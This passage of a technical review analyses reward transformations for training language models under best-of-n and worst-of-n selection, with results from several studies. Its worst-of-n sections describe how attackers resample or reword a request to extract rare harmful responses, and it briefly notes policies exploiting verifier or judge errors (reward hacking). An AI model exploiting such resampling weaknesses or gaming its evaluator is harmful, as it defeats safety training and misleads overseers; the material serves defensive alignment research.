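Its KL divergence is then about Var(Φ)/(2β²). The win rate exceeds one half by about Cov(Φ(u), n²·u^(2n−1)/(2n − 1))/β, where u is uniform between 0 and 1. At a fixed small divergence, the share of the attainable gain in win rate that Φ achieves is therefore the correlation between Φ(u) and u^(2n−1). This correlation is √(3(4n − 1))/(2n + 1) for the plain rank and √(4n − 1)/(2n) for its logarithm.

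| Share of the attainable gain | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rank, u | 100% | 92% | 75% | 30% |
| Logarithm, log u | 87% | 66% | 48% | 18% |
| Exponential, e^(5u) | 86% | 99% | 98% | 53% |
| Exponential, e^(10u) | 69% | 89% | 99% | 69% |

The plain rank is reasonable for best-of-2 but loses a quarter of the gain at n = 4 and most of it at n = 32. The two exponentials are within about a percent of the optimum at the values of n for which Balashankar and colleagues recommend them. Neither exponential is near the optimum at n = 32, where the ideal reward is u⁶³.

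The logarithm, the transformation used in best-of-n distillation (BOND), does worst at n = 2 and above. It rises as much between ranks 0.01 and 0.02 as between 0.5 and 1, so most of its range separates bad responses from very bad ones. Sessa and colleagues noted when deriving the BOND reward that this concave shape encourages a model to avoid bad responses more strongly than it encourages good ones. That is valuable when users see a single response, but with best-of-n, training on the logarithm uses much of its KL budget to avoid responses that selection already discards.

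A policy that perfectly imitates best-of-N beats the reference model with probability N/(N + 1) when both use best-of-n at inference. This is because keeping the best of n responses from the policy is the same as keeping the best of n·N reference responses. The win rate does not depend on n, so raising n at deployment does not increase the distilled model's advantage. A reward transformation that favors the top ranks can achieve a higher win rate with the same divergence from the reference.

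These percentages apply to very small KL divergences, where the gains themselves are small. At a divergence of 0.01 and n = 4, the ideal transformation raises the win rate from 50% to about 57%, the plain rank raises it to 55% and the logarithm to 54%. Under heavier tuning, at a divergence of 0.19, the logarithm imitates best-of-2 and reaches a best-of-4 win rate of 67%. At the same divergence, Theorem 3 gives about 71% for the plain rank and 77% for e^(10u). The logarithm therefore achieves 62% of e^(10u)'s gain, compared with about half under light tuning.

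The best Φ also becomes steeper as tuning becomes heavier. A better policy has fewer responses in the lower ranks, so F(v) falls below v and the integral in Corollary 2 concentrates near the top. But Matrenok and colleagues prove that when β is very small, the choice of Φ no longer matters, provided Φ is strictly increasing and has a finite value at the top rank. Nearly all of the policy's responses then rank close to 1, where any smooth Φ is practically a straight line, and changing its slope has the same effect as changing β. Transforming the reward therefore helps most when the KL penalty is strong enough to keep the policy near the reference.

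### Results on dialogue and summarization

Balashankar and colleagues tested the method for best-of-n on helpfulness in multi-turn dialogues, using about 44,000 preference examples from Anthropic, and on summarizing Reddit posts. The reference policy was Google's PaLM-2 S, fine-tuned on the preferred responses in the data, and the reward model was another PaLM-2 S trained on the preferences. They drew K = 100 reference responses per prompt and trained with values of β from 0.01 to 0.09, which gave a curve of win rate against KL divergence for each method.

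The baselines were PPO on the raw reward, BoNBoN, BOND and IPO. IPO (identity preference optimization) learns from preference pairs, and its objective has the same optimum as training on the plain rank. All four methods optimize the quality of a single response.

At n = 4, the exponential transformation with t = 10 did best. Its best-of-4 win rate against the reference policy was higher than the strongest baseline's by up to 3 points on helpfulness and up to 8 points on summarization. The gains on both tasks were larger at n = 32, which agrees with the toy analysis, in which the single-response objectives lose more as n grows.

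Further tests on the helpfulness data varied both the transformation and n. As the toy calculation predicted, e^(5u) had a higher win rate than e^(10u) for best-of-2 and a lower one for best-of-4. Both exponentials beat all the baselines at n = 2, 4 and 32. Balashankar and colleagues conclude that the transformations do not overfit to one value of n. This is plausible when n is larger than planned, because in the light-tuning figures a transformation made for n = 4 still achieves more than twice the plain rank's share at n = 32. The figures give less support when n is smaller than planned, since e^(10u) falls slightly below the plain rank at n = 2. Its measured advantage over IPO at n = 2 must therefore come partly from heavier tuning or from something other than the transformation.

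Calibration itself may explain some of the improvement. With no selection at deployment, the best Φ is the plain rank, and Balashankar and colleagues also compared that version of InfAlign-CTRL with the baselines on ordinary win rate. It had a better trade-off between win rate and divergence on helpfulness and harmlessness, and it matched the best baselines on summarization. IPO has the same optimum as this version, so the difference must lie in how well each method reaches it. Balashankar and colleagues attribute the gain to the robustness of ranks, including against reward hacking. The improvement on helpfulness at n = 4 therefore combines the effects of calibration and transformation. The effect of transformation is clearer on summarization, where calibration alone gave no advantage but the transformed reward won by up to 8 points.

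The judge is another reason for caution. Balashankar and colleagues measured win rates with a larger model, PaLM-2 M. It agreed with the human labels on 77.7% of helpfulness pairs and 76.4% of summarization pairs, which is respectable given that, as they note, human raters often agree with one another less than 77% of the time. But the judge and the reward model belong to the same model family and were trained on the same preference datasets, so they may share mistakes, and a policy that exploits a shared mistake would appear to improve.

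GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek introduced, is a different kind of baseline. It draws a group of responses to each prompt from the policy in training and measures each reward relative to the group. This also calibrates rewards by prompt, but it needs new samples throughout training. On ordinary win rate, InfAlign-CTRL with the plain rank performed about as well as GRPO, and both came close to the trade-off of best-of-n sampling from the reference policy, which is nearly optimal by that measure.

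For the best-of-4 comparison, Balashankar and colleagues restricted GRPO to the same number of scored responses as InfAlign-CTRL. They kept the policy that generated the groups fixed, used groups of 100 and trained for two epochs. InfAlign-CTRL did better than this version at best-of-4 and about equally well on ordinary win rate. The result supports the transformation, because GRPO's objective does not account for selection. However, it does not show how InfAlign-CTRL compares with standard GRPO, which refreshes the generating policy during training.

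They also tried rewind-and-repeat, which keeps drawing responses until one reaches the 85th percentile of the reference policy's rewards for the prompt, or until it has drawn 32. Theorem 2 does not cover this procedure, because the threshold comes from the reference policy rather than the tuned policy's own ranking. The exponential transformations still beat the baselines on the helpfulness data. This suggests that favoring the top ranks helps under other procedures that keep only good responses, even where the toy model cannot identify the best Φ.

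### How many reference responses the ranks need

All of this assumes that the developer knows the rank of each response, whereas in practice the rank comes from K samples. Lemma 6 in Balashankar and colleagues limits the error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated rank differs from the true one by no more than

√(log(2/δ) / (2K))

for every response to the prompt at once. For K = 100 and 95% confidence, this is about 0.14. Halving the bound takes four times as many reference responses.

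An error of 0.14 is fairly tolerable when the reward is the plain rank, since the reward is off by the same amount. If the reward is e^(10u), the same error multiplies it by e^1.4, or about four. However, the bound is pessimistic for top-ranked responses. The standard error of the estimate for a single response at rank u is √(u(1 − u)/K), which is 0.05 at the median but only 0.01 at the 99th percentile. An error of 0.01 changes e^(10u) by about 10%, which is acceptable.

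Estimating ranks from 100 reference samples becomes a bigger problem as n grows. A response that beats all 100 samples gets the rank 1, whether its true rank is 0.99 or 0.9999. For n = 4 this hardly matters, because the ideal reward u⁷ is 0.93 at the 99th percentile and 1 at the top. For n = 32, the ideal reward u⁶³ is 0.53 at the 99th percentile, so almost half of its range lies where 100 samples can barely distinguish one response from another. A transformation that steep would need more than 100 samples to be useful. The gentler e^(10u) gives up part of the gain but can be estimated with K = 100. Sessa and colleagues had the same problem in distillation, where the target distribution includes the estimated rank raised to the power N − 1 and errors grow with N. They used 16 samples per prompt and kept N small by distilling in rounds.

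The problem gets worse as training succeeds. The reference policy beats all 100 of its own stored samples only about 1% of the time, but a policy that perfectly imitated best-of-16 would place 15% of its responses above the 99th percentile. Matrenok and colleagues note that rank rewards in general become less informative when a model improves far beyond its reference policy, and they propose updating the reference policy and continuing in rounds. This restores resolution at the top, but the KL penalty then limits only the drift within each round, not the total drift from the original model.

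Another approach is to model the upper tail of the reward distribution instead of sampling it. *What should post-training optimize?* (2026) uses a Gaussian model for the highest rewards and finds it a reasonable local approximation for the reward scores it examined. The accuracy of the estimate depends on that assumption.

Far fewer than 100 reference responses may be enough, but the evidence comes from training on the plain rank. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20. When the training responses came from the reference model, performance rose steadily with the number of reference responses. When the training responses came from a stronger model, one to three reference responses worked almost as well as more, because most of the training responses already ranked near the top and additional samples barely changed their estimated ranks.

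A single reference response would not be enough when training for best-of-n. If there are no ties, the estimated rank is either 0 or 1, so the reward takes only the values Φ(0) and Φ(1). Every increasing Φ then gives the plain rank on a different scale, and the developer would be training for single responses whichever one they chose.

Calibration with K = 100 takes a moderate amount of computation. It requires only forward passes and happens once per prompt, before training. Balashankar and colleagues count a backward pass as twice the computation of a forward pass. Their training lasted the equivalent of 80 epochs, or 240 forward passes per prompt. Calibration added another 100, about 29% of the total. The share would be higher for a shorter training run, or if a developer needed several hundred reference responses per prompt to support a steeper transformation.

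## Training against an adversary who keeps the worst sample

Best-of-n selection is meant for choosing a good response, but an attacker can use the same procedure to get harmful material out of a model, sending one request many times and keeping the most harmful reply. Balashankar and colleagues model this as worst-of-n, in which the policy generates n independent responses and the attacker keeps the one with the lowest reward. The reward measures harmlessness, so this response is the most harmful.

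Repeated attempts make rare failures likely. If a model responds harmfully to a request once in 1,000 attempts on average, the chance of at least one harmful response in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A safety test that draws one response per request will nearly always miss such a failure.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained open models on 313 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A judge model classified the responses, and drawing more samples gives it more chances to wrongly flag a safe one. If it wrongly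 flagged one safe response in 10,000, it would mark about 63% of requests even for a perfectly safe model. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the judge's error rate was smaller than that, at least on Olmo's responses.

Deployment increases the number of requests as well as the number of samples. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that the highest probability of a bad response among the tested requests grows predictably with the number of requests. They used this to forecast failures for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

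### The mirrored win rate and reward

Worst-of-n multiplies the probability of a response by n(1 − u)^(n−1), where u is its rank among the policy's responses, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. With n = 4, the lowest-ranked response becomes four times as likely and the median response half as likely. The factor depends only on rank, so Theorem 2 applies, and a developer can use the toy generator to choose the reward transformation, as with best-of-n.

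Let F(u) again be the probability that a tuned response has a rank of at most u among the reference policy's responses. The worst-of-n win rate is

W = n ∫₀¹ (1 − F(u))^n · (1 − u)^(n−1) du.

The worst of n reference responses falls at rank u with density n(1 − u)^(n−1), and all n tuned responses rank higher with probability (1 − F(u))^n. The ideal transformation satisfies

Φ(u) = −n² ∫ᵤ¹ (1 − v)^(n−1) · (1 − F(v))^(n−1) dv

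f(u) ∝ exp(Φ(u)/β), where F is the cumulative distribution of f.

Under light tuning F(v) is close to v, and the integral gives

Φ(u) ≈ −(n²/(2n − 1)) · (1 − u)^(2n−1).

This is the best-of-n reward u^(2n−1) with u replaced by 1 − u and the sign flipped. The same counting argument explains it, except that the side with the lowest of the 2n responses loses. For n = 4, moving a response from the bottom to the 10th percentile raises its reward by about 52% of the reward's range, while moving it from the median to the top raises it by less than 1%.

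Balashankar and colleagues approximate this shape with −e^(tu) for negative t. On the toy generator, t = −5 almost matched the fixed-point solution at n = 2, as did t = −10 at n = 4. The logarithm of the rank did badly under best-of-n but beat the plain rank here, because it is steep at low ranks, where the selected responses now fall.

Large n creates two practical problems. A set of 100 stored reference responses is too small to rank the worst responses precisely, as it is at the top of the ranking. A one-in-200 failure and a one-in-a-million failure would both usually get rank 0. Training also can't penalize a failure that is never sampled. With 80 samples per prompt, a one-in-a-thousand failure would appear on only about 8% of the prompts where it can occur.

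The objective can also give little weight to the worst prompts, just as pass@100 gives little weight to the easiest ones. For n = 1,000, cutting the rate of harmful responses to a prompt from 0.1% to 0.01% lowers the attacker's chance of getting one from 63% to about 10%, whereas cutting it from 50% to 10% leaves that chance at almost 100%. Training for worst-of-1,000 would therefore mostly improve the model on prompts where it is already nearly safe.

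### The harmlessness experiment

Balashankar and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, with about 42,000 preference examples. They used the same kinds of reference policy, reward model and baselines as in their helpfulness experiment. Tuning with t = −10, the value that had also worked best with the toy generator, gave the best trade-off between worst-of-4 win rate and KL divergence. Its win rate was up to 5 points higher than the strongest baseline's.

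The transformation probably explains less than half of that advantage. BOND, one of the baselines, trains toward the optimum for the logarithm of the rank. At a KL divergence of 0.19, the win rate formula gives 82% for −e^(−10u), 80% for the logarithm and 75% for the plain rank. In theory, then, the new reward should raise the win rate only about 2 points above that of a perfectly trained BOND policy. The rest of the advantage could come from explicit calibration, which also improved the ordinary win rate on harmlessness, or from how closely each method reached its optimum.

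The judge was again PaLM-2 M, which agreed with the human labels on 77.0% of harmlessness pairs. Worst-of-n relies more on the judge's accuracy than an ordinary comparison does, because the result depends on the few responses at the bottom of the ranking. Win rate is also a relative measure, so a tuned model's worst response could usually beat the reference model's worst response even when both are harmful.

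### Other training on the lower tail

A separate line of work trains on conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. CVaR at level α is the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Worst-of-n weights each rank u by n(1 − u)^(n−1) instead of using a cutoff. The two can be matched by average rank, which is 1/(n + 1) for the worst of n responses and α/2 within the worst fraction α. Worst-of-4 then corresponds to α = 0.4, worst-of-19 to α = 0.1, and an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts to α ≈ 0.002.

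In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) generate one continuation for each prompt in a batch and, after a warm-up period, update the model only on those with the lowest rewards. Since each continuation has a different prompt, the method focuses on hard prompts more than on unlucky samples. They tuned GPT-2 to continue film reviews positively and scored it on the most negative openings. The average sentiment score was −0.44, against −1.16 for ordinary tuning and −2.61 for the untuned model, though scores varied by about 0.4 to 0.5 between training runs. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, was slightly worse, rising from 44.3 to 47.4.

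Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, apply CVaR within each prompt, which is closer to worst-of-n. Their objective for a prompt is the largest value, over all thresholds η, of

η − (1/α) · E[max(η − G, 0)],

where G is a response's reward minus its KL charge, β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)). At the best η, this equals the CVaR of G. A small network predicts η, and the policy takes α as an input, so that an operator can choose the degree of caution at deployment.

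Their main results come from a Pythia model with only 70 million parameters. On a safety task, they averaged the harmlessness score over the worst 20% of responses. Chaudhary and colleagues' method scored 5.57 when trained at α = 0.9 and 8.48 at α = 0.1, and the adjustable policy scored 8.54. Over the worst 80% of responses, the scores were 8.74, 9.14 and 9.19 respectively, so training on the tail did not harm broader performance. It may have done so on film reviews, where training at α = 0.1 scored 0.79 over the worst 80% and training at α = 0.9 scored 0.89, but the standard deviations were about 0.25.

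Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Gemma 4 as a separate judge and again found the adjustable policy about as good as models trained for each level. They acknowledge that learned scorers are imperfect substitutes for human judgement, and that they have no general way to choose α.

### One model facing both kinds of selection

A deployed model may face users who keep the best of n responses and attackers who keep the worst. If both rank responses by the same score, the light-tuning calculation shows how much training for one helps with the other. Training on a given reward achieves a share of the attainable worst-of-n gain equal to the correlation between that reward and −(1 − u)^(2n−1). For a policy tuned for best-of-4, the reward is u⁷ and the worst-of-4 function is −(1 − u)⁷. Each has variance 1/15 − 1/64 = 0.0510, and their covariance is 0.0156, so the correlation is 0.31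 and the policy gets about 31% of the attainable worst-of-4 gain.

| Reward | Share of best-of-4 gain | Share of worst-of-4 gain |
|---|---|---|
| u⁷, ideal for best-of-4 | 100% | 31% |
| −(1 − u)⁷, ideal for worst-of-4 | 31% | 100% |
| e^(10u) | 99% | 28% |
| −e^(−10u) | 28% | 99% |
| Logarithm, log u | 48% | 95% |
| Plain rank, u | 75% | 75% |
| u⁷ − (1 − u)⁷ | 81% | 81% |

The results are similar with heavier tuning. At a divergence of 0.19, tuning with e^(10u) raises the worst-of-4 win rate from 50% to 60%, whereas tuning with −e^(−10u) raises it to 82%. As n grows, a policy tuned for best-of-n also gets a smaller share of the attainable worst-of-n gain, only about 3% at n = 32.

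The last row of the table is the ideal reward for an objective that adds the two win rates with equal weight. By Theorem 1, the ideal reward is the derivative of the objective, so this reward is the sum of the ideal rewards for each win rate. At n = 4 it is little better than the plain rank, so a developer could reasonably skip the transformation. At n = 32 it achieves about 72% of each gain, compared with 30% for the plain rank.

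These figures make the conflict look mild, because any increasing reward moves probability from lower to higher ranks and so can't reduce the worst-of-n win rate. That holds only if tuning can raise or lower each response separately. In the safe-or-risky example, where tuning can change only how often the model takes each approach, the worst-of-4 value is

½(1 − 0.7q)⁴ + ½(0.3q)⁴,

with q the probability of the risky approach. The reference policy scores 0.090. The policy that maximizes best-of-4 value minus the KL penalty scores 0.030, and the ordinary KL-regularized optimum scores 0.353. Training for best-of-4 here makes the model three times worse against an attacker, because it spreads the rewards out. A language model probably falls between the two cases, and how far it can separate good attempts from bad ones matters more than the choice of Φ.

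In practice, users select for helpfulness and attackers for harm. Because the policy also depends on the prompt, a developer can train for best-of-n on ordinary requests and worst-of-n on dangerous ones. The two goals then conflict most on requests that both users and attackers send. For these, a developer could add a helpfulness reward to a harmlessness reward, but Balashankar and colleagues warn that one reward tends to dominate a weighted sum. Replacing each reward with its rank at least puts both on the same scale.

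Another option is to constrain harm. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) maximize a helpfulness reward, with the usual KL penalty, while requiring the distribution of a separate harm cost to improve on the reference policy's by a set amount. They compare the two distributions quantile by quantile and can weight the higher-cost quantiles more heavily. One of their weightings, (1 + λ)q^λ at quantile q, makes the weighted cost exactly the expected highest cost among n draws when λ = n − 1, so it is a form of worst-of-n. However, they pool costs across prompts, so the n draws would come from different requests.

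Experiments with fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B models compared a power weighting and a CVaR weighting with Safe RLHF, which constrains only the average cost. The study's cost model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's responses safe, compared with 96% for the power version and 97% for the CVaR version. The CVaR version was less helpful than Safe RLHF, while the power version was about as helpful. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests absent from training, GPT-4o-mini chose the power version's response in 30% of comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 21%, with ties in the rest. These tests compare single responses, so they do not measure what happens when users and attackers both select among several responses.

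### How attackers differ from the model

Worst-of-n assumes that the attacker repeats one prompt, but an attacker can also reword it. Angell and colleagues found that even rewrites with no adversarial intent can change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. Suppose a request produces a harmful response once in 100,000 attempts, but one of ten rewordings does so once in 100. A thousand attempts at the original have about a 1% chance of producing at least one harmful response, whereas a hundred attempts at each rewording have at least a 63% chance. Training that improves the worst responses to one wording protects against this only as far as the model generalizes to the others.

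The independence assumption holds when an attacker resends an identical request to a system that keeps no memory of it. It fails if the attacker uses each reply to revise the next request, and the win rate formula doesn't cover that case.

Worst-of-n training assumes that the attacker ranks harm as the reward model does, but the two rankings can differ. An attacker may want accurate, usable information, while a harmlessness model trained on general preferences may give its lowest scores to insults, so training would target the wrong responses. The assumption can also lead to overestimating the risk, because an attacker who can't tell correct information from plausible errors gains less from repeated sampling than the formula implies.

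Ranks also do not measure how harmful a response is in absolute terms. The transformed reward penalizes the lowest-ranked response to a request for gardening advice as heavily as the worst response to a dangerous request. When the reference policy usually complies with a harmful request, even its median response may be unacceptable, yet −(1 − u)⁷ scores that response almost as high as the best one. A developer who cares about the absolute level of harm would need a cost with a meaningful threshold, as in Safe RLHF, alongside the ranks or in place of them.

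## Best-of-n-aware fine-tuning with a verifier

InfAlign-CTRL prepares a model for best-of-n selection by changing the reward. Chow and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead changed the objective, so that training directly maximizes the quality of the response that best-of-n returns. They worked on mathematics and code, where a program can check answers during training even if only a learned verifier is available at deployment.

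Below, r(y) is the verifier's score, used to select one of the n samples, and R(y) is the true reward, which measures the quality of the selected sample.

### Replacing the argmax with a tilted policy

Training a policy by gradient ascent requires the derivative of an output's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters. For a single sample this is ∇log π(y), which any training library can compute. Best-of-n outputs the argmax of r over n draws, which has no useful derivative because a small change in the scores usually leaves the winner unchanged and occasionally replaces it abruptly. Chow and colleagues considered smooth substitutes for the argmax but rejected them because they add approximation error and a lot of computation.

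They relied instead on a result of Gui and colleagues, that best-of-n is almost the same as the policy multiplied by an exponential factor:

π_bon(y) ≈ π(y) · exp(λₙ Q(y)) / Z

Here Q(y) is the probability that y scores at least as high as a fresh response from the same policy, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The constant λₙ depends only on n and is set so that the tilted policy has the same KL divergence from π as best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n. It is about 4.9 for n = 4 and 33 for n = 32, and close to n + 1 for large n.

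The approximation is good when no two responses tie. Exact best-of-4 makes the top-ranked response 4 times as likely and the median response half as likely, while the tilted policy gives factors of 4.95 and 0.42. The average rank of the selected response is 0.800 under exact best-of-4 and 0.804 under the tilted policy. At n = 32 the two policies are practically identical.

Q resembles InfAlign's calibrated reward, which ranks a response against the fixed reference policy and so stays constant during training. Q instead ranks the response against the policy being trained, so it changes with every update, and the gradient has to include that change.

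A developer can avoid differentiating the argmax by treating selection as part of the environment and multiplying the log-probability gradients of all n samples by the winner's reward. Later work on set-level policy gradients starts from this estimator. The tilted form has the advantage of showing how each competing response affects the outcome.

### The reinforcement learning and supervised versions

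Taking the logarithm of the tilted policy gives log π(y) + λₙ Q(y) − log Z. Let b be the expected true reward of the selected response. Chow and colleagues' gradient (their Lemma 2) is then the average of

(R(y) − b) · [∇log π(y) − λₙ · 1{r(y′) > r(y)} · ∇log π(y′)],

where y is the response that best-of-n selects, y′ is an ordinary sample from the policy, and the indicator 1{…} equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

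The first term is the usual one, which makes a selected response more likely if it did better than average. The second term adjusts the probability of every response y′ that the verifier scores higher than the selected one, since any such y′ would have been selected instead if sampled. It makes these responses less likely if the selected response was good and more likely if it was bad. With a learned verifier, this trains the policy to avoid wrong answers that the verifier overrates, which a single-sample objective cannot do.

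In Chow and colleagues' derivation, an inaccurate b biases the gradient, although they call b a baseline for reducing variance. In ordinary policy gradients, subtracting any constant from the reward leaves the average gradient unchanged. Here b comes from differentiating Z, and y does not come from π itself, so the value of b affects the average gradient. They trained a value network to estimate b.

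The supervised version, BoN-SFT, uses expert answers instead of a true reward. It maximizes the log-probability that best-of-n would return the expert answer. The gradient raises the probability of the expert answer and lowers that of the model's own best-of-n winner. It also tends to raise the probability of responses that the verifier scores between the two, since these would beat the model's winner but not the expert answer. At n = 1, the constant λₙ is zero, and the method reduces on average to ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

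| Method | Selector during training | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| BoN-SFT | Learned verifier | Expert answers |
| BoN-RL-V | Learned verifier | True reward for the selected response |
| BoN-RL-S | True reward | Nothing further |
| BoN-RLB | True reward, right or wrong | Correct and wrong samples, and a failure rate for each prompt |
| BoN-RLB(P) | True reward, right or wrong | Correct samples only, and a failure rate for each prompt |

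The general reinforcement learning methods generate n responses for each prompt, but the first term of the gradient uses only one of them. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that this is inefficient for large n, and suggest approximating the best-of-n distribution with a distilled model in the style of BOND. The last two methods in the table avoid some of this inefficiency by using a closed form that exists when answers are either right or wrong.

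### The gradient for right-or-wrong rewards

Suppose the selector is the ground truth and a response to some prompt is correct with probability p. Best-of-n then succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is pass@n. Differentiating gives

n(1 − p)^(n−1) · ∇p.

Standard reinforcement learning on a single response follows ∇p. Training for best-of-n therefore multiplies each prompt's ordinary gradient by n(1 − p)^(n−1), which is n times the probability that the other n − 1 attempts all fail. At n = 32, this factor is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ for a prompt that the policy fails half the time, 1.2 at a 90% failure rate and 23 at 99%. It exceeds 1 only when the failure rate is above about 89%.

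For a given prompt, pass@n depends on the policy only through the success probability p, so varied responses have no value in themselves. But the model often cannot predict which strategy will solve a given problem. Mixing strategies then spreads its successes over more prompts, which raises the benchmark's pass@n even if the average success rate stays the same.

Chow and colleagues' Lemma 3 states the gradient in a less direct form, as a sum of two averages over the responses that best-of-n selects. Correct responses have the weight

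g⁺ = n(1 − p)^(n−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^n),

wrong responses have the weight

g⁻ = n(1 − p) / p,

and a plus sign joins the two terms.

The lemma can be checked against the direct derivative. Best-of-n returns a correct response with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, and the average of ∇log π over correct responses is ∇p/p. The first term is therefore n(1 − p)^(n−1) · ∇p/p. Best-of-n returns a wrong response with probability (1 − p)^n, and the average of ∇log π over wrong responses is −∇p/(1 − p), because whatever probability the correct responses gain, the wrong ones lose. The second term is −n(1 − p)^n · ∇p/p. Adding them gives

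n(1 − p)^(n−1) · ∇p · (1 − (1 − p))/p = n(1 − p)^(n−1) · ∇p,

which agrees with the direct derivation. Lemma 3 is correct, and so is its plus sign.

With the plus sign, the update makes a selected wrong response more likely. Chow and colleagues interpret the lemma the opposite way, as shifting probability away from wrong responses, and their pseudocode for BoN-RLB subtracts the second term. With the subtraction, the total becomes n(1 − p)^(n−1) · ∇p · (2 − p)/p. It still points toward a higher success rate on each prompt, but it is 3 times too large at a 50% failure rate, 19 times at 90% and 199 times at 99%. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, BoN-RLB concentrated on the hardest prompts far more than its own objective requires. Chow and colleagues also argue that pushing probability away from wrong answers makes the policy explore, because the probability first moves to the policy's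 favored responses and then away from those if they fail too. This mechanism depends on the subtraction, so it doesn't follow from the best-of-n objective.

Walder and Karkhanis's pass@k gradient also rewards wrong responses. With k equal to the number of samples drawn, a wrong response receives full credit whenever another sample in the set is correct. The expected gradient depends on the average difference in credit between correct and wrong responses, which gives the same factor, k(1 − p)^(k−1).

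The plus sign in Lemma 3 makes the gradient estimate noisy. At n = 32 and a 1% success rate, the two terms are about 2,343 and −2,320 times ∇p, so the true gradient is only about 23 times ∇p. A training run that estimates each term from a few samples can easily get the gradient's sign wrong. Chow and colleagues warned that large weights could destabilize training and limited the estimated failure rate to between 1% and 99%, but g⁻ can still reach 3,168 at n = 32.

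BoN-RLB(P) avoids this by training only on the model's own correct responses, with the weight p · g⁺. The average gradient is the same, but the weight always lies between 0 and 1. At n = 32, the weight is 0.85 for a 1% success rate, 0.13 for 10% and practically zero for 50%, so the method mostly skips problems that the model can already solve.

BoN-RL-S applies the general gradient to right-or-wrong rewards, where nearly all responses tie. The tilted policy is then a poor copy of best-of-n. At a 1% success rate and n = 32, it would return a correct response 1.4% of the time, whereas best-of-n does so 27.5% of the time. The training procedure is less affected, because it draws n responses and really selects the best, using the tilted form only for the derivative. Working through Lemma 2 for this case gives the factor

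B(1 − B) · [1/(p(1 − p)) + λₙ], with B = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Factor multiplying ∇p at n = 32 | 50% failure | 90% failure | 99% failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient: Lemma 3 and BoN-RLB(P) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 | 23 |
| BoN-RL-S | 0.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 | 27 |
| BoN-RLB with the pseudocode's minus sign | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 23 | 4,700 |

The BoN-RL-S gradient is thus close to the exact gradient wherever the exact gradient is large enough to matter. On prompts with failure rates between 90% and 99%, its factor is at most about 30% too large.

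All these figures assume the trainer knows the failure rate. BoN-RLB(P) estimates it as the fraction of wrong answers among the samples it trains on, which introduces a bias. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) differentiates pass@k directly, arrives at the same factor, and estimates it for each response from the other samples only, which removes the bias.

### Results on mathematics and code

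Chow and colleagues tested the methods on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For mathematics, they trained on 12,000 problems from MATH and tested on the remaining 500. For code, they trained on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and tested on HumanEval, in which a model completes functions and unit tests check them. The verifier was a separate 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, trained on solutions from a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to predict whether a solution is correct. The reinforcement learning runs used a training budget of m = 32 responses per prompt unless stated otherwise.

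BoN-RL-V did best when the learned verifier made the selection, raising the 2-billion-parameter model's best-of-32 accuracy on MATH from 26.8% to 30.8%. BoN-RL-S and BoN-RLB, which were trained with the true reward as selector, also improved on the untuned model but did substantially worse than BoN-RL-V. A policy apparently has to be trained with the verifier used at deployment to learn which of its mistakes that verifier misses.

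The methods ranked differently when the ground truth made the selection. BoN-RL-S raised pass@32 on MATH from 60.0% to 67.0%, while BoN-RL-V did not improve it significantly. On HumanEval, BoN-RLB(P) did best, raising pass@16 from 61.6% to 67.1%. Standard reinforcement learning, with one sample per prompt, lowered HumanEval pass@16 to 59.8% and slightly lowered pass@32 on MATH. Both kinds of training had access to correct answers, but only training that accounted for selection improved the result, which is direct evidence for the mismatch between single-sample training and selection.

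The evidence from BoN-RL-V is weaker on this point. Single-sample accuracy also rose from 22% to 26%, as large a gain as at best-of-32. Selecting from 32 samples added about 4.8 points to accuracy both before and after tuning. Chow and colleagues report larger gains at larger n, but by these figures the model mainly became better at mathematics. They suggest that drawing 32 candidates during training lets the policy find good responses that it would otherwise rarely see. That would make best-of-n a better way to train even if it isn't used at deployment.

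The comparison with standard training is also uneven for this measure. RL-V, the baseline that Chow and colleagues single out as performing poorly, uses the verifier's score as its reward, so it can learn to exploit the verifier's errors. BoN-RL-V uses the verifier to select a response but scores that response against the true answer, so part of its advantage must come from using the true answers in training.

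The gains were measured on small test sets. On a test of 500 problems, 4 points are 20 problems and 7 points are 35. The standard error of a single accuracy is about 2 points, though comparing two models on the same problems reduces the noise. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gain of 5.5 points is nine problems. Results for the 9-billion-parameter model fit the overall pattern, with BoN-RL-V again giving the best accuracy with the learned verifier and BoN-RL-S the best pass@n on MATH. The tuned models also improved on two mathematics benchmarks absent from training, Functional MATH and MathOdyssey, and at sampling temperatures other than the one used in training.

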